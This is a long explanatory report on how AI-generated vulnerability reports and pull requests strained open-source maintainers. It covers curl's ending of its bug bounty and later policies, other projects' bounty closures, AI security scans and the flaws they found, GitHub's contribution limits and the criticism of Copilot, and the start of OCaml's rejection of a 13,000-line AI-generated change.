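Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, is a better match. In April it suspended payments because it was getting many illegitimate AI-generated reports, according to heise's *Due to AI*. It still credits people for valid reports, but they must check their findings by hand and supply screenshots, and it treats careless reports as spam.

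TYPO3 (2026), a system for managing websites, first ended rewards for flaws in its extensions and then closed its whole public bounty. It had spent its bounty budget for the year. Its security team was also getting many reports of low or medium severity, a growing number of them made with AI tools, and several people often sent the same finding. Like curl, TYPO3 hoped that fewer reports would come without the money. But since TYPO3 had spent its whole bounty budget, it must have been paying for real flaws, so slop cannot have been its only problem.

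Closures may also push reporters on to the programmes that still pay. The Apache Software Foundation, the organisation behind Log4j, stopped accepting reports through huntr.com, a platform that offered bounties for flaws in some of its projects. Reports had surged and their quality had collapsed, "perhaps due to other bounty programmes closing", as the foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* put it, or perhaps because AI tools had spread. If the closures are to blame, each project that ends its bounty reduces its own load partly by adding to that of other projects. But curl cannot have caused the surge at Log4j, which began a month before Stenberg's proposal.

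Large companies had more room to adjust. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google had warned in March about invented bugs and trivial findings in AI-generated reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product flaws until 2027 under its open-source bounty, which pays up to 31,337 dollars. Google blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Its bounties paid out 17 million dollars in 2025 (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*), so a shortage of money is an unlikely reason for the pause.

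Google instead changed the rewards for bugs in its Chrome browser. After earlier cuts, it raised some rewards in October, quadrupling the base rate for memory-safety flaws, with a focus on complex ones, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*. Higher pay for difficult findings keeps skilled people interested without raising the reward for easy ones. But people can still submit invented difficult findings, which someone has to check.

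## What happened at curl after the bounty ended

In January Stenberg thought that ending the bounty might even improve curl's security, because the team would waste less time on false reports. Stenberg admitted there was a "non-zero risk" that the volume of reports would stay high anyway, and said the team would deal with that if it happened.

The early signs were mixed. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that turning off the bounty "may not make much difference", as Brockmeier reported. At his FOSDEM talk a few days earlier, an audience member had said that AI slop reports rose 600% at a project that had never paid for reports, and asked what it could do instead. Stenberg replied that every way of limiting reports also makes it harder to submit good ones.

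By Stenberg's weekly email of 12 February, reports to curl had declined. He did not trust the drop, because the team had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. The team had already received AI slop there, along with a report of a real vulnerability that had been in the code for more than two decades. Two weeks later the flow had "dried out substantially", but Stenberg wondered whether the "sloptimists" just hadn't found the new address yet. Going back to HackerOne might bring them back.

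### What GitHub's private reporting lacked

The team went back anyway, on 1 March, because GitHub's tool for private security reports did not suit the way the team worked. Stenberg had started a list of missing features within days of the switch to GitHub, and it had 14 items by his email of 6 February.

Several of the gaps made slop harder to handle. curl publishes every report once the team has dealt with it, but GitHub offered no way to publish a rejected report. The team could not label reports as AI slop to count them. It also could not block a sender directly from a report, or discuss an abusive sender in comments hidden from that sender. Being unable to publish bad reports mattered more to curl than it would to most projects, because curl relied on public ridicule as a deterrent.

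Other gaps affected reports of real flaws. GitHub emailed the full text of each report to the team, with no option to turn this off, so details of an unfixed flaw could leak from the email chain. As a CVE Numbering Authority, curl can issue its own CVE numbers, but GitHub's form did not let the team enter one. Maintainers had to add the security team to each report by hand, and curl's automated tests did not run on the private copies of the code where they would prepare a fix.

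Plain email would have been worse, because the team would have struggled to see which of several open reports still needed attention and would have had no easy way to publish the rejected ones. Few of GitHub's competitors offered private security reporting.

### High-quality chaos

The reports came back in March. On 3 April Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that the AI slop tsunami had become a "plain security report tsunami". Stenberg said many of the reports were really good and that they took up hours of his day. According to his weekly emails of early April, ten reports arrived in one week and seven in the next, of which the team confirmed one. By 18 April curl was averaging one report every 20 hours.

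Stenberg called this "high-quality chaos" in a blog post of that name on 22 April. Reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and 15 to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as in the years before the AI slop. A much larger share than before described ordinary bugs. Almost every reporter had used AI. They rarely mentioned it, but Stenberg could tell from the wording and from detailed duplicate reports that people writing on their own would not have produced.

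The AI tools were good at finding mistakes but poor at judging whether a mistake was a security problem. People can find this hard to judge too. In April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided it was just a bug. Several other reports had revealed nothing worse than unclear documentation.

Developers from more than twenty other projects told him in a Mastodon poll that they saw the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and developers who had seen a surge were probably more likely to answer. But the projects included Ruby, where HackerOne's January comparison had found no meaningful increase, so the surge seems to have reached Ruby later than curl.

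At the end of May, Stenberg said curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He already worked about 50 hours a week on curl and was now working more, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was concerned about his hours. He also worried about his teammates.

### The workload in numbers

Stenberg charted the time between reports, the share that were slop, the share that were ordinary bugs, and the confirmed rate for a talk on 6 October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The table collects the values he gave in his posts and emails. The times for 2024 and 2025 are calculated from the 86 and 181 reports curl received in those years.

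| Measure | Before 2025 | 2025 | 2026, after the bounty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time between reports | 102 hours (2024) | 48 hours | 20 hours (April) |
| AI slop | rare | about 20% by July | "practically gone" since spring |
| Confirmed rate | above 15% | below 5% | 15–16% (April) |
| Ordinary bugs | about 19% | no separate figure | about 43% |

Vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs together made up roughly a third of reports in the bounty's first years and almost 60% in 2026. Few of the remaining 40% or so can have been slop in the old sense. Some were probably duplicates, and others probably described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, which Stenberg calls a common theme.

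A rough calculation shows why the work grew. At one report a day and the 2026 percentages, curl would receive about 57 reports of vulnerabilities, 157 of ordinary bugs and 151 of neither in a year. In 2025 it would have received about 9, 34 and 138, if the share of ordinary bugs was still 19%. On these assumptions, the team had several times as many real problems to handle, while the number of reports that were neither hardly changed.

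Real problems also take longer to handle than false reports. The team can close a false report once it has disproved the claim, but for a real vulnerability it must still prepare a fix and an advisory, work out which version introduced the flaw, and agree on everything with the reporter. In his October slides, Stenberg put the work at hours to days per report. The fix itself was usually quick, but the reports rarely included one.

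The slides also included an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost 315 dollars and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, sorting them would cost 128,000 dollars in labour, about 400 times the cost of the scan. Contrast Security has products to sell, but half an hour is not inflated by curl's standards, since Stenberg estimated in 2025 that a report took three or four people at least that long.

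### The Mythos scan and the summer

In April the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said it was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations could use it at first. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, offered Stenberg access. He signed a contract but still had no access weeks later, and someone else eventually ran the scan for him.

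Stenberg received the report on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the word "confirmed" amused him, since nobody at curl had confirmed anything. After several hours of work, the security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives about limitations that curl already documented, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives among them.

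Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. He conceded that comparing Mythos with those tools was unfair to it, because they had gone first and found the easy bugs. He also thought that all modern AI models were much better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers, and that a project that did not use them was leaving its flaws for attackers to find.

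The next release of curl, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any earlier release. Four were medium severity and 14 were low. One dated from March 2001. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributed the discoveries to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. That gives the scan too much credit, because the flood of reports had begun about two months earlier.

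The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July, which they called the "summer of bliss". One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. The rules for CVE numbering authorities require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case came up. The maintainers went back to reviewing proposed features and polishing documentation, and some travelled. Stenberg thought the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from it, but he would have been surprised if they had.

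### A real attack through HTTP/2

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the most serious flaw in curl for years, found with a new tool called OSS Scanner. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it.

The attack starts when a program uses curl to upload data to a hostile server over HTTP/2. The server halts the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but leaves the connection open. curl shuts the transfer down but doesn't erase one pointer to the transfer's details in memory. The program then frees that memory. While closing everything else, curl can put new data from the server in the same place, follow the old pointer and run the attacker's code.

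An attacker would need a lot of luck. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker has to know what kind of processor the victim uses, and the malicious data has to fit into about 23 bytes. A crash is much more likely, so the team rated the flaw high rather than critical. It was the first high-severity flaw in curl since October 2023.

The fake HTTP/3 report of May 2025 had described a similar attack. Tong's report included a ready-made test environment in which the team could watch the attack work, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. It then released the next version two weeks early, on 14 October, with fixes for 22 vulnerabilities.

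The three curl releases from June to October fixed 49 vulnerabilities, compared with 87 found through the bounty in almost seven years.

### The measures of October 2026

Stenberg decided to use some spare time on Saturday 17 October to catch up on security reports. About ten new ones arrived each day that weekend and in the days that followed. He spent most of the week on them, and by his weekly email of 24 October the team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release.

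On 20 October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that curl would stop handling most reports in private. From 26 October, reporters had to post low- and medium-severity flaws on GitHub, where anyone could read them before a fix existed. Reports of high and critical flaws would stay private on HackerOne, and reporters unsure of the severity could still start there. Over the previous few years, the team had quickly been able to determine that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity.

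The security lead of Node.js had proposed something similar in February. Stenberg did not expect public handling to reduce the work in each report, but he hoped more people would share it. Outsiders could help judge a claim, draft the advisory, write the fix and check it before release. Researchers with AI tools had begun looking for similar mistakes near every fix as soon as curl published it, and Stenberg wanted that scrutiny to come earlier.

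Minor reports thus returned to GitHub, eight months after curl had stopped using GitHub's private reporting tool. Unlike the private reports, public issues on GitHub have labels. A maintainer first labels each report for assessment, then changes the label to medium, low or none, and anyone may dispute the decision.

The policy lets attackers read about a flaw before users have the fix, possibly for several weeks. Stenberg called this unfortunate and unavoidable, so he limited the policy to less serious flaws. Some people also feared that a researcher would mistake a high-severity flaw for a minor one and post it publicly. He thought this unlikely because researchers almost never understate what they have found.

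The team had considered dismissing low-severity reports. But a reporter can appeal when a project refuses to give a flaw a CVE number, as one did with curl in February, and another body may then issue the number. Stenberg decided instead to be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. AI tools often found strange combinations of options that no real program would use, and he saw no benefit to users in treating those as security flaws.

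Pull requests became a problem too. In January Stenberg had not yet seen AI slop among them, and in his slides of 6 October he still described the flood as limited to security reports. By 24 October he was reporting that pull requests made with AI had risen steeply over the past month. Some were not very good, and many contributors pasted in long AI-generated explanations, perhaps because they did not understand the change themselves. curl responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI. In its disclosure policy, curl now also asks people to explain security problems briefly "in your own human voice".

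### Why curl does not ignore reports made with AI

Opponents of AI often told Stenberg to ignore the slop, by which they meant anything made with AI. He objected to that use of the word in *ignore the slop* (22 October 2026). To him, slop means material that is wrong or misleading, but the reports he now received were typically accurate, though far too wordy.

His main argument was that a vulnerability can harm users however someone found it, so ignoring a proven one because of the method leaves them exposed. He accepted that people can object to AI on ethical grounds, but thought curl could not "in good faith" pretend the flaws did not exist.

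He also argued that curl has practical reasons to fix flaws, even though open-source projects give no guarantees and so no law forces it to. Curl has a reputation for quality, and some of its maintainers sell support contracts that include secure releases. Those customers would have reason to complain if the team left known flaws in the code.

A ban on AI-assisted reports would also shut out every reporter. According to Stenberg, all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the preceding months involved AI to some extent. A year and a half earlier, the team had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help, and curl would have lost almost nothing by banning them.

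The July pause is the best objection to Stenberg's argument, because curl ignored vulnerability reports for a month and he was delighted with the result. But the pause only delayed the reports, since researchers could submit them in August. Refusing AI-assisted reports for good would leave some flaws unfixed until an attacker used them. Stenberg's argument also lets the team decide how much attention to give real but harmless bugs, and he wanted to be stricter about those.

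### Anthropic's scan of November 2026

At the end of October, Max Dymond, one of curl's maintainers, signed the project up for regular scans with OSS Scanner, which Anthropic offers to important open-source projects. Early on 5 November, the team received an automated email about 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low. Anthropic also listed 23 ordinary bugs. The team had not yet analysed these by 18 November, when Stenberg (2026) described the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

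Stenberg posted the 45 claims on GitHub one by one over several days, to spare his colleagues. They reached these verdicts:

| curl's verdict | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The five vulnerabilities included the one Anthropic had rated medium. The completely wrong claim had the problem backwards, and the proposed change would have created the flaw it was meant to prevent.

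Of the scan's 45 claims, 41 (91%) were real bugs, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. That vulnerability rate is below curl's average for 2026, partly because curl's standard had become stricter. The team would probably have accepted a few more of the claims as vulnerabilities in the spring.

Most of the 41 problems were theoretical, in that no user had ever run into them. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long text and write the fix. Eleven bugs were still open after two weeks. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial, though he assumed that other people with similar tools would have reported the same problems separately.

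The same tool had found the dangerous HTTP/2 flaw in September, so the long list of mostly trivial findings may contain another serious one, and a maintainer can't safely skip the list.

### Whether ending the bounty worked

AI slop decreased, as Stenberg had hoped in January. The drop is hard to attribute to the end of the bounty alone, because the reward, the platform and the quality of the AI tools all changed within a few weeks.

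In February, after curl had stopped paying bounties and moved from HackerOne to GitHub, reports fell. In March, curl returned to HackerOne but still paid no bounties, and reports rose above their old level. The move to GitHub therefore probably explains much of the February dip, and ending the payments clearly did not keep the volume down.

The slop, however, did not return when curl went back to HackerOne. The missing reward would explain that, but so would better AI tools. Someone who asked a chatbot for a flaw in 2025 might have received one in a function that didn't exist, while the same low-effort question in April 2026 might have produced a real bug. The other projects in Stenberg's poll also saw more good reports, and they can't all have closed a bounty that winter. Ending a reward may drive bad reporters away, but it cannot by itself produce hundreds of accurate reports from new ones.

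Some evidence still suggests that bounty money attracts slop. Nextcloud in April and Google in October still complained of invalid reports to their bounty programs, although better tools were available to everyone by then. Google is a very different target from curl, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that better tools do not always get rid of slop where there is a bounty.

Stenberg hoped that people would keep reporting real flaws without pay, and they did, at least judging by the totals. Nothing so far has confirmed AMR's fear that flaws would pile up undiscovered. The totals don't show whether the skilled researchers who used to earn bounties stayed, and Tong, who reported the worst flaw of the year, works for a company with its own reasons to look for flaws.

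Better tools also explain why people report flaws without being paid. Under the rule in the previous section, a report that takes ten minutes and has a 15% chance of success is worth sending if the sender values the credit at about 33 dollars. In his October slides, Stenberg described bounties as a product of an "artisanal era", when projects had to pay people to spend time looking for flaws. No longer needing to pay is a better reason for ending curl's bounty than slop turned out to be. At 2025 rates, curl would have paid about 17,000 dollars for the 18 flaws fixed in June, a sixth of everything the bounty had ever paid out, though people were sending reports anyway.

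The security team now doesn't have enough time to handle the reports. In May, Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so the project could pay more developers. No new companies signed up in July, when only paying customers could count on help.

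## The criticism that GitHub was making the problem worse

curl's AI slop arrived mostly as security reports. At other projects, such as the game engine Godot, it arrives mostly as pull requests on GitHub, and some maintainers hold GitHub partly responsible. GitHub hosts most open-source projects, including curl. Each project has a repository there, which holds its code, and it receives pull requests and issues, the threads in which people report bugs or ask for features. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, also sells Copilot, an AI tool that can write both. So GitHub runs the queues that maintainers have to work through and sells a tool that adds to them.

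### The request to block Copilot

On 19 May 2025, GitHub announced public previews of two Copilot features. One fills in an issue form from a short description of the problem or an uploaded image. The other is a coding agent that changes code on its own, opens a pull request and revises it when people comment. According to Slashdot, GitHub promised that writing issues would be faster "without sacrificing quality".

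The developer Andi McClure asked on GitHub's discussion forum for a way to block Copilot-generated issues and pull requests. Her post drew more than 500 upvotes in less than a day, according to *Open Source Maintainers Demand Ability to Block Copilot-Generated Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2025). McClure considered machine-written submissions a waste of her time and a violation of her projects' code of conduct. She intended to close them without a reply, so that the people who sent them would be wasting their time too. She wanted a checkbox that would turn off Copilot's tools for one repository or a whole account. If GitHub refused and junk submissions became a problem, she might stop accepting issues and pull requests altogether, or move them to Codeberg, a rival site.

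GitHub users can normally block other accounts. McClure tried to block the account named copilot but couldn't, apparently because GitHub had exempted it. Ending that exemption would have met at least part of her request without any new feature.

That would have been only a partial answer, because issues written with Copilot did not reliably show where they came from, either on the website or in the data GitHub provides to other programs. A maintainer who banned AI submissions could not enforce the ban by looking at the sender's name. McClure complained that she would have to introduce "a verbal CAPTCHA", a test to tell people from machines.

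By September 2025, McClure's request had received more upvotes than any other discussion on GitHub's forum in the previous twelve months. A complaint that users could not turn off Copilot's code reviews came second. Neither had an answer, according to Slashdot's *Some Angry GitHub Users Are Rebelling Against GitHub's Forced Copilot AI Features*, which cited a report by The Register. TechRadar's *Angry GitHub users want to ditch Copilot features "forced" upon them* reported that McClure thought support for her position had grown over the preceding six months.

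The upvotes show how many people disliked the feature, but they are weak evidence of how much junk it produced. McClure's threat applied only if junk became a problem. In a discussion of her request, one maintainer of several fairly popular projects said they had received no Copilot issues or pull requests.

### Whether GitHub gains from AI slop

Stefan Prodan, a core maintainer of the deployment tool Flux CD, made the best-known argument about GitHub's motives. InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* quoted him as saying that AI slop is overwhelming maintainers and that the platforms hosting their projects have "no incentive to stop it". He argued that the platforms would rather inflate the number of AI-generated contributions to show shareholders that their AI products are valuable.

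Some of this is on record. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors on an earnings call on 30 July 2025 that Copilot had reached 20 million users. The blogger jsr6720, who cited The Register for the figure in *ai op out is a lot like a free u2 album*, added that this is easy when the product is in your face in every app. GitHub also released the issue-writing feature without giving maintainers a way to filter the results, and it left the most popular request on its forum unanswered for months.

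The claim that GitHub stayed silent to protect Copilot's numbers is a reasonable inference, but nobody has produced a statement or internal document that confirms it. Slop also wouldn't much inflate the figures that GitHub and Microsoft publicise. Nadella counted users rather than contributions. GitHub's favourite measure of growth is merged pull requests, which are those that maintainers have accepted, and maintainers rarely merge slop. Merged pull requests rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million in June 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

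That last point comes from *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* by Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026). They searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in the title or with a label, and found 1,786 after removing false matches. Maintainers typically closed these pull requests within three days.

Slop also costs GitHub money, because it runs automated tests for public projects free of charge and a stranger's useless pull request can trigger them. "No incentive" is therefore too strong. Prodan's argument is more convincing in a weaker form, in which GitHub has a reason to reduce slop but also a reason to prefer remedies that leave people free to use Copilot. GitHub's 2026 releases fit that version quite well.

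### The older complaint about contribution counts

Critics accused GitHub of rewarding volume long before it sold an AI tool. Every user's profile shows a calendar whose squares turn darker green the more the person contributes, and some people fill it in to impress employers. Opening a pull request counts as a contribution even if the maintainers reject it. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, an annual event called Hacktoberfest offered a T-shirt for four pull requests. Projects received so many trivial changes that the organisers restricted the event to projects that had opted in.

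GitHub has conceded part of this criticism. In February 2026 Wolf, who directs its open-source programmes, wrote that GitHub's idea of a contribution "still leans heavily toward code authorship". She wanted to give more credit to people who sort issues, test software or write documentation. She also wrote that contributing for visibility or career benefits was neither new nor wrong.

On 18 June GitHub extended the credit for code to release notes, which it can generate by listing the pull requests in a new release. These notes used to name only Copilot as the author of a pull request it had opened, but now also name the developer who asked for it, according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). The change applies only to merged pull requests, so it doesn't directly reward slop, and the notes tell readers that Copilot was involved. But it gives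 people another reason to have Copilot open pull requests on well-known projects in the hope that one gets merged.

It is hard to say how much slop comes from people collecting green squares on their GitHub profiles. The 1,786 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found labelled as slop came from 1,074 people, most of whom had sent only one, though one person had sent 52. That doesn't look like the work of people sending pull requests in bulk, but someone who sent one to each of a hundred projects would mostly go uncounted, because few maintainers label slop. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had even one labelled case, and two projects accounted for 42% of the total.

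### GitHub's reply in February 2026

Early in 2026, Camilla Moraes, a product manager at GitHub, opened a discussion titled "Exploring Solutions to Tackle Low-Quality Contributions on GitHub". Wolf followed on 12 February with the blog post about open source's Eternal September. She cited curl's decision to end its bounty and Ghostty's move towards accepting code by invitation, and called such measures "rational responses to an imbalance" between the effort of creating a contribution and reviewing it.

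Maintainers could now turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, the people with permission to change the project's code. Turning them off also hides old pull requests from everyone, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). Restricting them to collaborators still lets everyone read and comment.

Neither setting would have helped curl, because its false reports had come through HackerOne and its pull requests were not yet a problem. curl was receiving security reports through GitHub when Wolf wrote, but it stopped after a month because GitHub's reporting tool lacked features the team needed.

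heise's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* criticised the post for not naming the problem clearly. Wolf had written that it was tempting to see slop as a recent phenomenon but that maintainers had always dealt with noise, and heise pointed out that Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, is one of the biggest promoters of AI. Wolf was right that bad contributions are old, as Hacktoberfest shows. But she also wrote that AI can produce a pull request in seconds, and that part is new. By the end of May GitHub had become more direct: GitHub's *Maintainer Month Update* described the problem under the heading "AI Slop at Scale", although it added that the underlying difficulty was broader than AI.

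Some developers objected to the settings themselves. One called them "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) because they would keep newcomers out, and suggested that GitHub should instead detect pull requests made by AI agents and let projects block them. Others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse contributions and had been asking for such a setting for years. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026), which recounted the exchange, found no reply to the critic from GitHub's staff.

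That critic and McClure wanted much the same thing. A setting that keeps out all outside contributors doesn't help a project that wants to block AI submissions but still welcome strangers. Another developer complained that GitHub would rather let maintainers close pull requests to the whole public than let them block Copilot's.

### Limits on how much one person can send

In April GitHub began letting moderators hide comments as "Low Quality". GitHub's *New Low Quality option in the Hide comment menu* (2026) explained that the existing labels, such as spam and abuse, did not fit the growing number of comments that were merely unhelpful.

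The more important change came on 17 June, when GitHub let projects cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. Someone who reaches the cap has to close a pull request, or get one merged, before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. Drafts don't count towards the cap, but pull requests opened by Copilot or another AI agent count against the person who uses it.

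GitHub argued that a cap on each user's open pull requests makes contributors choose their best work before a maintainer has to look at it. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, said the cap had made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, said that enthusiastic users had long sent many near-identical pull requests and that AI had accelerated this. GitHub picked these comments for its own blog, so they show that the cap helps some projects but not how many. Other projects use it more as a precaution. Choinière (2026) told colleagues in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* that the maintainers of GRASS, a program for working with maps, had set their cap at 20 so that no single user could flood them with pull requests. The setting accepts any number from 1 to 1,000.

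A limit on submissions to each project doesn't stop accounts that submit a little to many projects. In a reply to GitHub's May update, one developer described accounts that opened 45 issues in 43 projects in a day, while long-standing contributors spent up to half an hour explaining why a bot's submission was wrong. The developer asked only for a "High Activity" label beside the name of anyone who had opened more than about 30 issues or pull requests in a week. GitHub said it was exploring site-wide limits.

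The figures from Raskin and colleagues support this objection. If 1,074 people sent 1,786 slop pull requests, at most 712 of them (40%) came from someone who had already sent one. Even a rule that allowed each person only one pull request ever would have let the other 60% through. A cap on how many pull requests a person can have open at once would have stopped even fewer, because maintainers usually close slop within days. Such a cap can still be very useful to a project with a few prolific senders.

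It is too early to say whether the cap has reduced slop overall. Maintainers labelled 62 pull requests as slop in January, 342 in May and 335 in July, but those numbers also depend on how many maintainers use the label.

On 29 June GitHub let projects restrict issues to collaborators as well. This stops strangers from filing any issues, including those written with Copilot. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) considered this more serious than the limits on pull requests, because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report problems. A day after the announcement, Visual Studio Magazine counted only three comments on GitHub's forum, one of them unrelated.

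Several smaller changes followed. In August GitHub let organisations apply the caps to all their repositories at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). The same month, it let users close everything a person has open when blocking them (GitHub, 2026). The newsletter Main Branch reported that administrators can also archive a pull request, which closes it and hides it from everyone else.

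Since 28 October, a project can automatically exempt people from its cap if their account is old enough or the project has already merged some of their work. Merged work is good evidence that someone understands a project. Account age is weaker evidence, but checking it addresses a problem curl had on HackerOne, where banned users came back under new names. Both rules make things harder for honest newcomers, a risk Wolf had acknowledged in February. Some maintainers accept this trade-off. In a forum thread of the web framework Django, *Limiting PR creation to “verified” contributors/collaborators*, one contributor preferred updating a list of approved people by hand to dealing with the project's "PR nightmare".

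### Whether maintainers can now block AI submissions

None of the controls that Chiang listed on 20 November 2026 lets maintainers block submissions specifically because AI made them. Maintainers can block all strangers or limit how much each one submits, which also blocks or limits the strangers' AI submissions.

GitHub may have a practical reason for this besides a commercial one. A developer can have any AI tool write the code and then submit it from a personal account, and GitHub cannot reliably tell. Raskin and colleagues examined slop pull requests and found that only 14% of the people who submitted them disclosed that they had used AI. A general ban enforced by software would therefore miss most offenders or wrongly accuse some honest contributors.

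But McClure asked only for a way to switch off GitHub's own tool. GitHub knows when someone uses that tool, so a switch would be easy to build, though it would probably remove only a small part of the slop. Its absence doesn't matter much to maintainers who care mainly about their workload, but it matters more to those who object to GitHub itself supplying the tool. Suspicion about GitHub's motives is hardest to dismiss on this request, because technical difficulty does not explain the refusal.

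Most large projects don't seem to want a complete block anyway. Chiang cites the site Open Source Says No, which by 20 November had listed the AI policies of 221 large or widely used projects. Only 24, or 11%, ban AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accept AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review. A label that reliably shows when Copilot wrote something would help those projects more than a block, and McClure also found this missing in 2025.

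### AI review as a remedy

GitHub also sells AI as part of the solution, so it has products both for people who produce more code and for those who have to check it. Copilot has been able to review pull requests since February 2025, and since August 2026 it can automatically review those it opened itself. On 30 November GitHub introduced new review options, arguing that people cannot read every line of the growing volume of code. A typical review costs between $0.19 and $7.90, according to the copy of the announcement in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026).

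The price is low compared with the value of a maintainer's time. Click, a Python library for building command-line tools, had 291 of the slop pull requests in the study by Raskin and colleagues. Reviewing them all with the middle option, at $1.18 each, would cost about $340. But by GitHub's own measurements, that option finds 61% of the real problems, and a quarter of the problems it reports aren't real. It also can't determine whether maintainers want a change.

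*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examined what happened after projects adopted Copilot's reviewer in 2025. Pull requests and the work of reviewing them rose sharply at first. Later, people sent fewer pull requests, but bots continued to send more. Maintainers dealt with people's pull requests faster than before but took longer with those from bots. Xu and colleagues concluded that AI review makes reviewing more efficient but still increases the burden, because it encourages more contributions.

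This supports the critics only indirectly, because most of the bots in the study were simple programs that follow fixed rules, for example to update a project's dependencies. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they produced 1.7% of the pull requests. The study is evidence that making reviewing easier attracts more work, which could happen without any slop.

GitHub and Microsoft's Codename MDASH pilot looks more promising for maintainers. It narrowed thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which were sent privately to six projects, an average of about 16 each, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). The companies that ran the AI also sorted its findings, work that curl's security team had been doing for strangers. But the pilot covered only six projects, and it does nothing about the reports that everyone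 else sends.

### Gentoo's move to Codeberg

Gentoo, a Linux distribution that bans AI-generated contributions, announced plans in its review of 2025 to move its GitHub mirrors and pull requests to Codeberg, mainly because GitHub kept trying to push Copilot on Gentoo's repositories. Codeberg belongs to a non-profit in Berlin and doesn't sell an AI tool. Gentoo began accepting contributions there in February 2026.

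Leaving GitHub was easier for Gentoo than for most projects because it runs its own servers for its main code and bug reports, and used GitHub for copies of the code and pull requests from outsiders. A project that keeps everything on GitHub would also have to move its issues and automated tests, and ask contributors to open accounts on a site that fewer of them use. Gentoo gave Copilot's presence as its reason for moving, not a count of bad pull requests, so the move is better evidence of anger at GitHub than of how much slop GitHub caused.

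Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg has since changed its terms of service to ban contributions generated by large language models, which gives projects like Gentoo the rule they wanted from GitHub. But according to InfoQ, the RedMonk analyst Kate Holterhoff expected violations of such bans to become practically impossible to detect within a year or two.

Stenberg did not think that leaving GitHub would have protected curl from the AI slop, which had come through HackerOne. People seek out curl because so many devices contain it, and they would presumably have followed it to Codeberg.

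His argument was weaker in October than in January, because by then AI-made pull requests had become a problem at curl too. The project still stayed on GitHub, and it limited each contributor to two open pull requests, the kind of cap GitHub had introduced in June.

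## OCaml's rejection of a 13,000-line AI-generated change

In November 2025, two months before curl's decision, the maintainers of the programming language OCaml closed and locked a pull request containing more than 13,000 lines of AI-generated code. The case is part of the same dispute as curl's, but GitHub's later caps on open pull requests would not have helped OCaml, because the problem was the size of a single one. The code was not obviously slop. Its submitter said that it worked, so the maintainers had to decide whether working code justified weeks of checking.

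### What the change was meant to do

OCaml has two compilers, programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run. One, ocamlc, produces bytecode, an intermediate form that another program runs. The other, ocamlopt, produces native code, instructions the processor runs directly. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, developers typically use ocamlc while writing and testing, and ocamlopt for the finished program. Native code is harder to debug.

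A native program is a sequence of machine instructions, without the line numbers and variable names of the source code. To pause it at line 40 and show the value of a variable called total, a debugger has to find the instruction that line 40 was compiled into and the place where total is stored at that moment. That place may be one processor register now and a different one three instructions later. DWARF is a standard format in which compilers record this information so that general-purpose debuggers like GDB and LLDB can use it.

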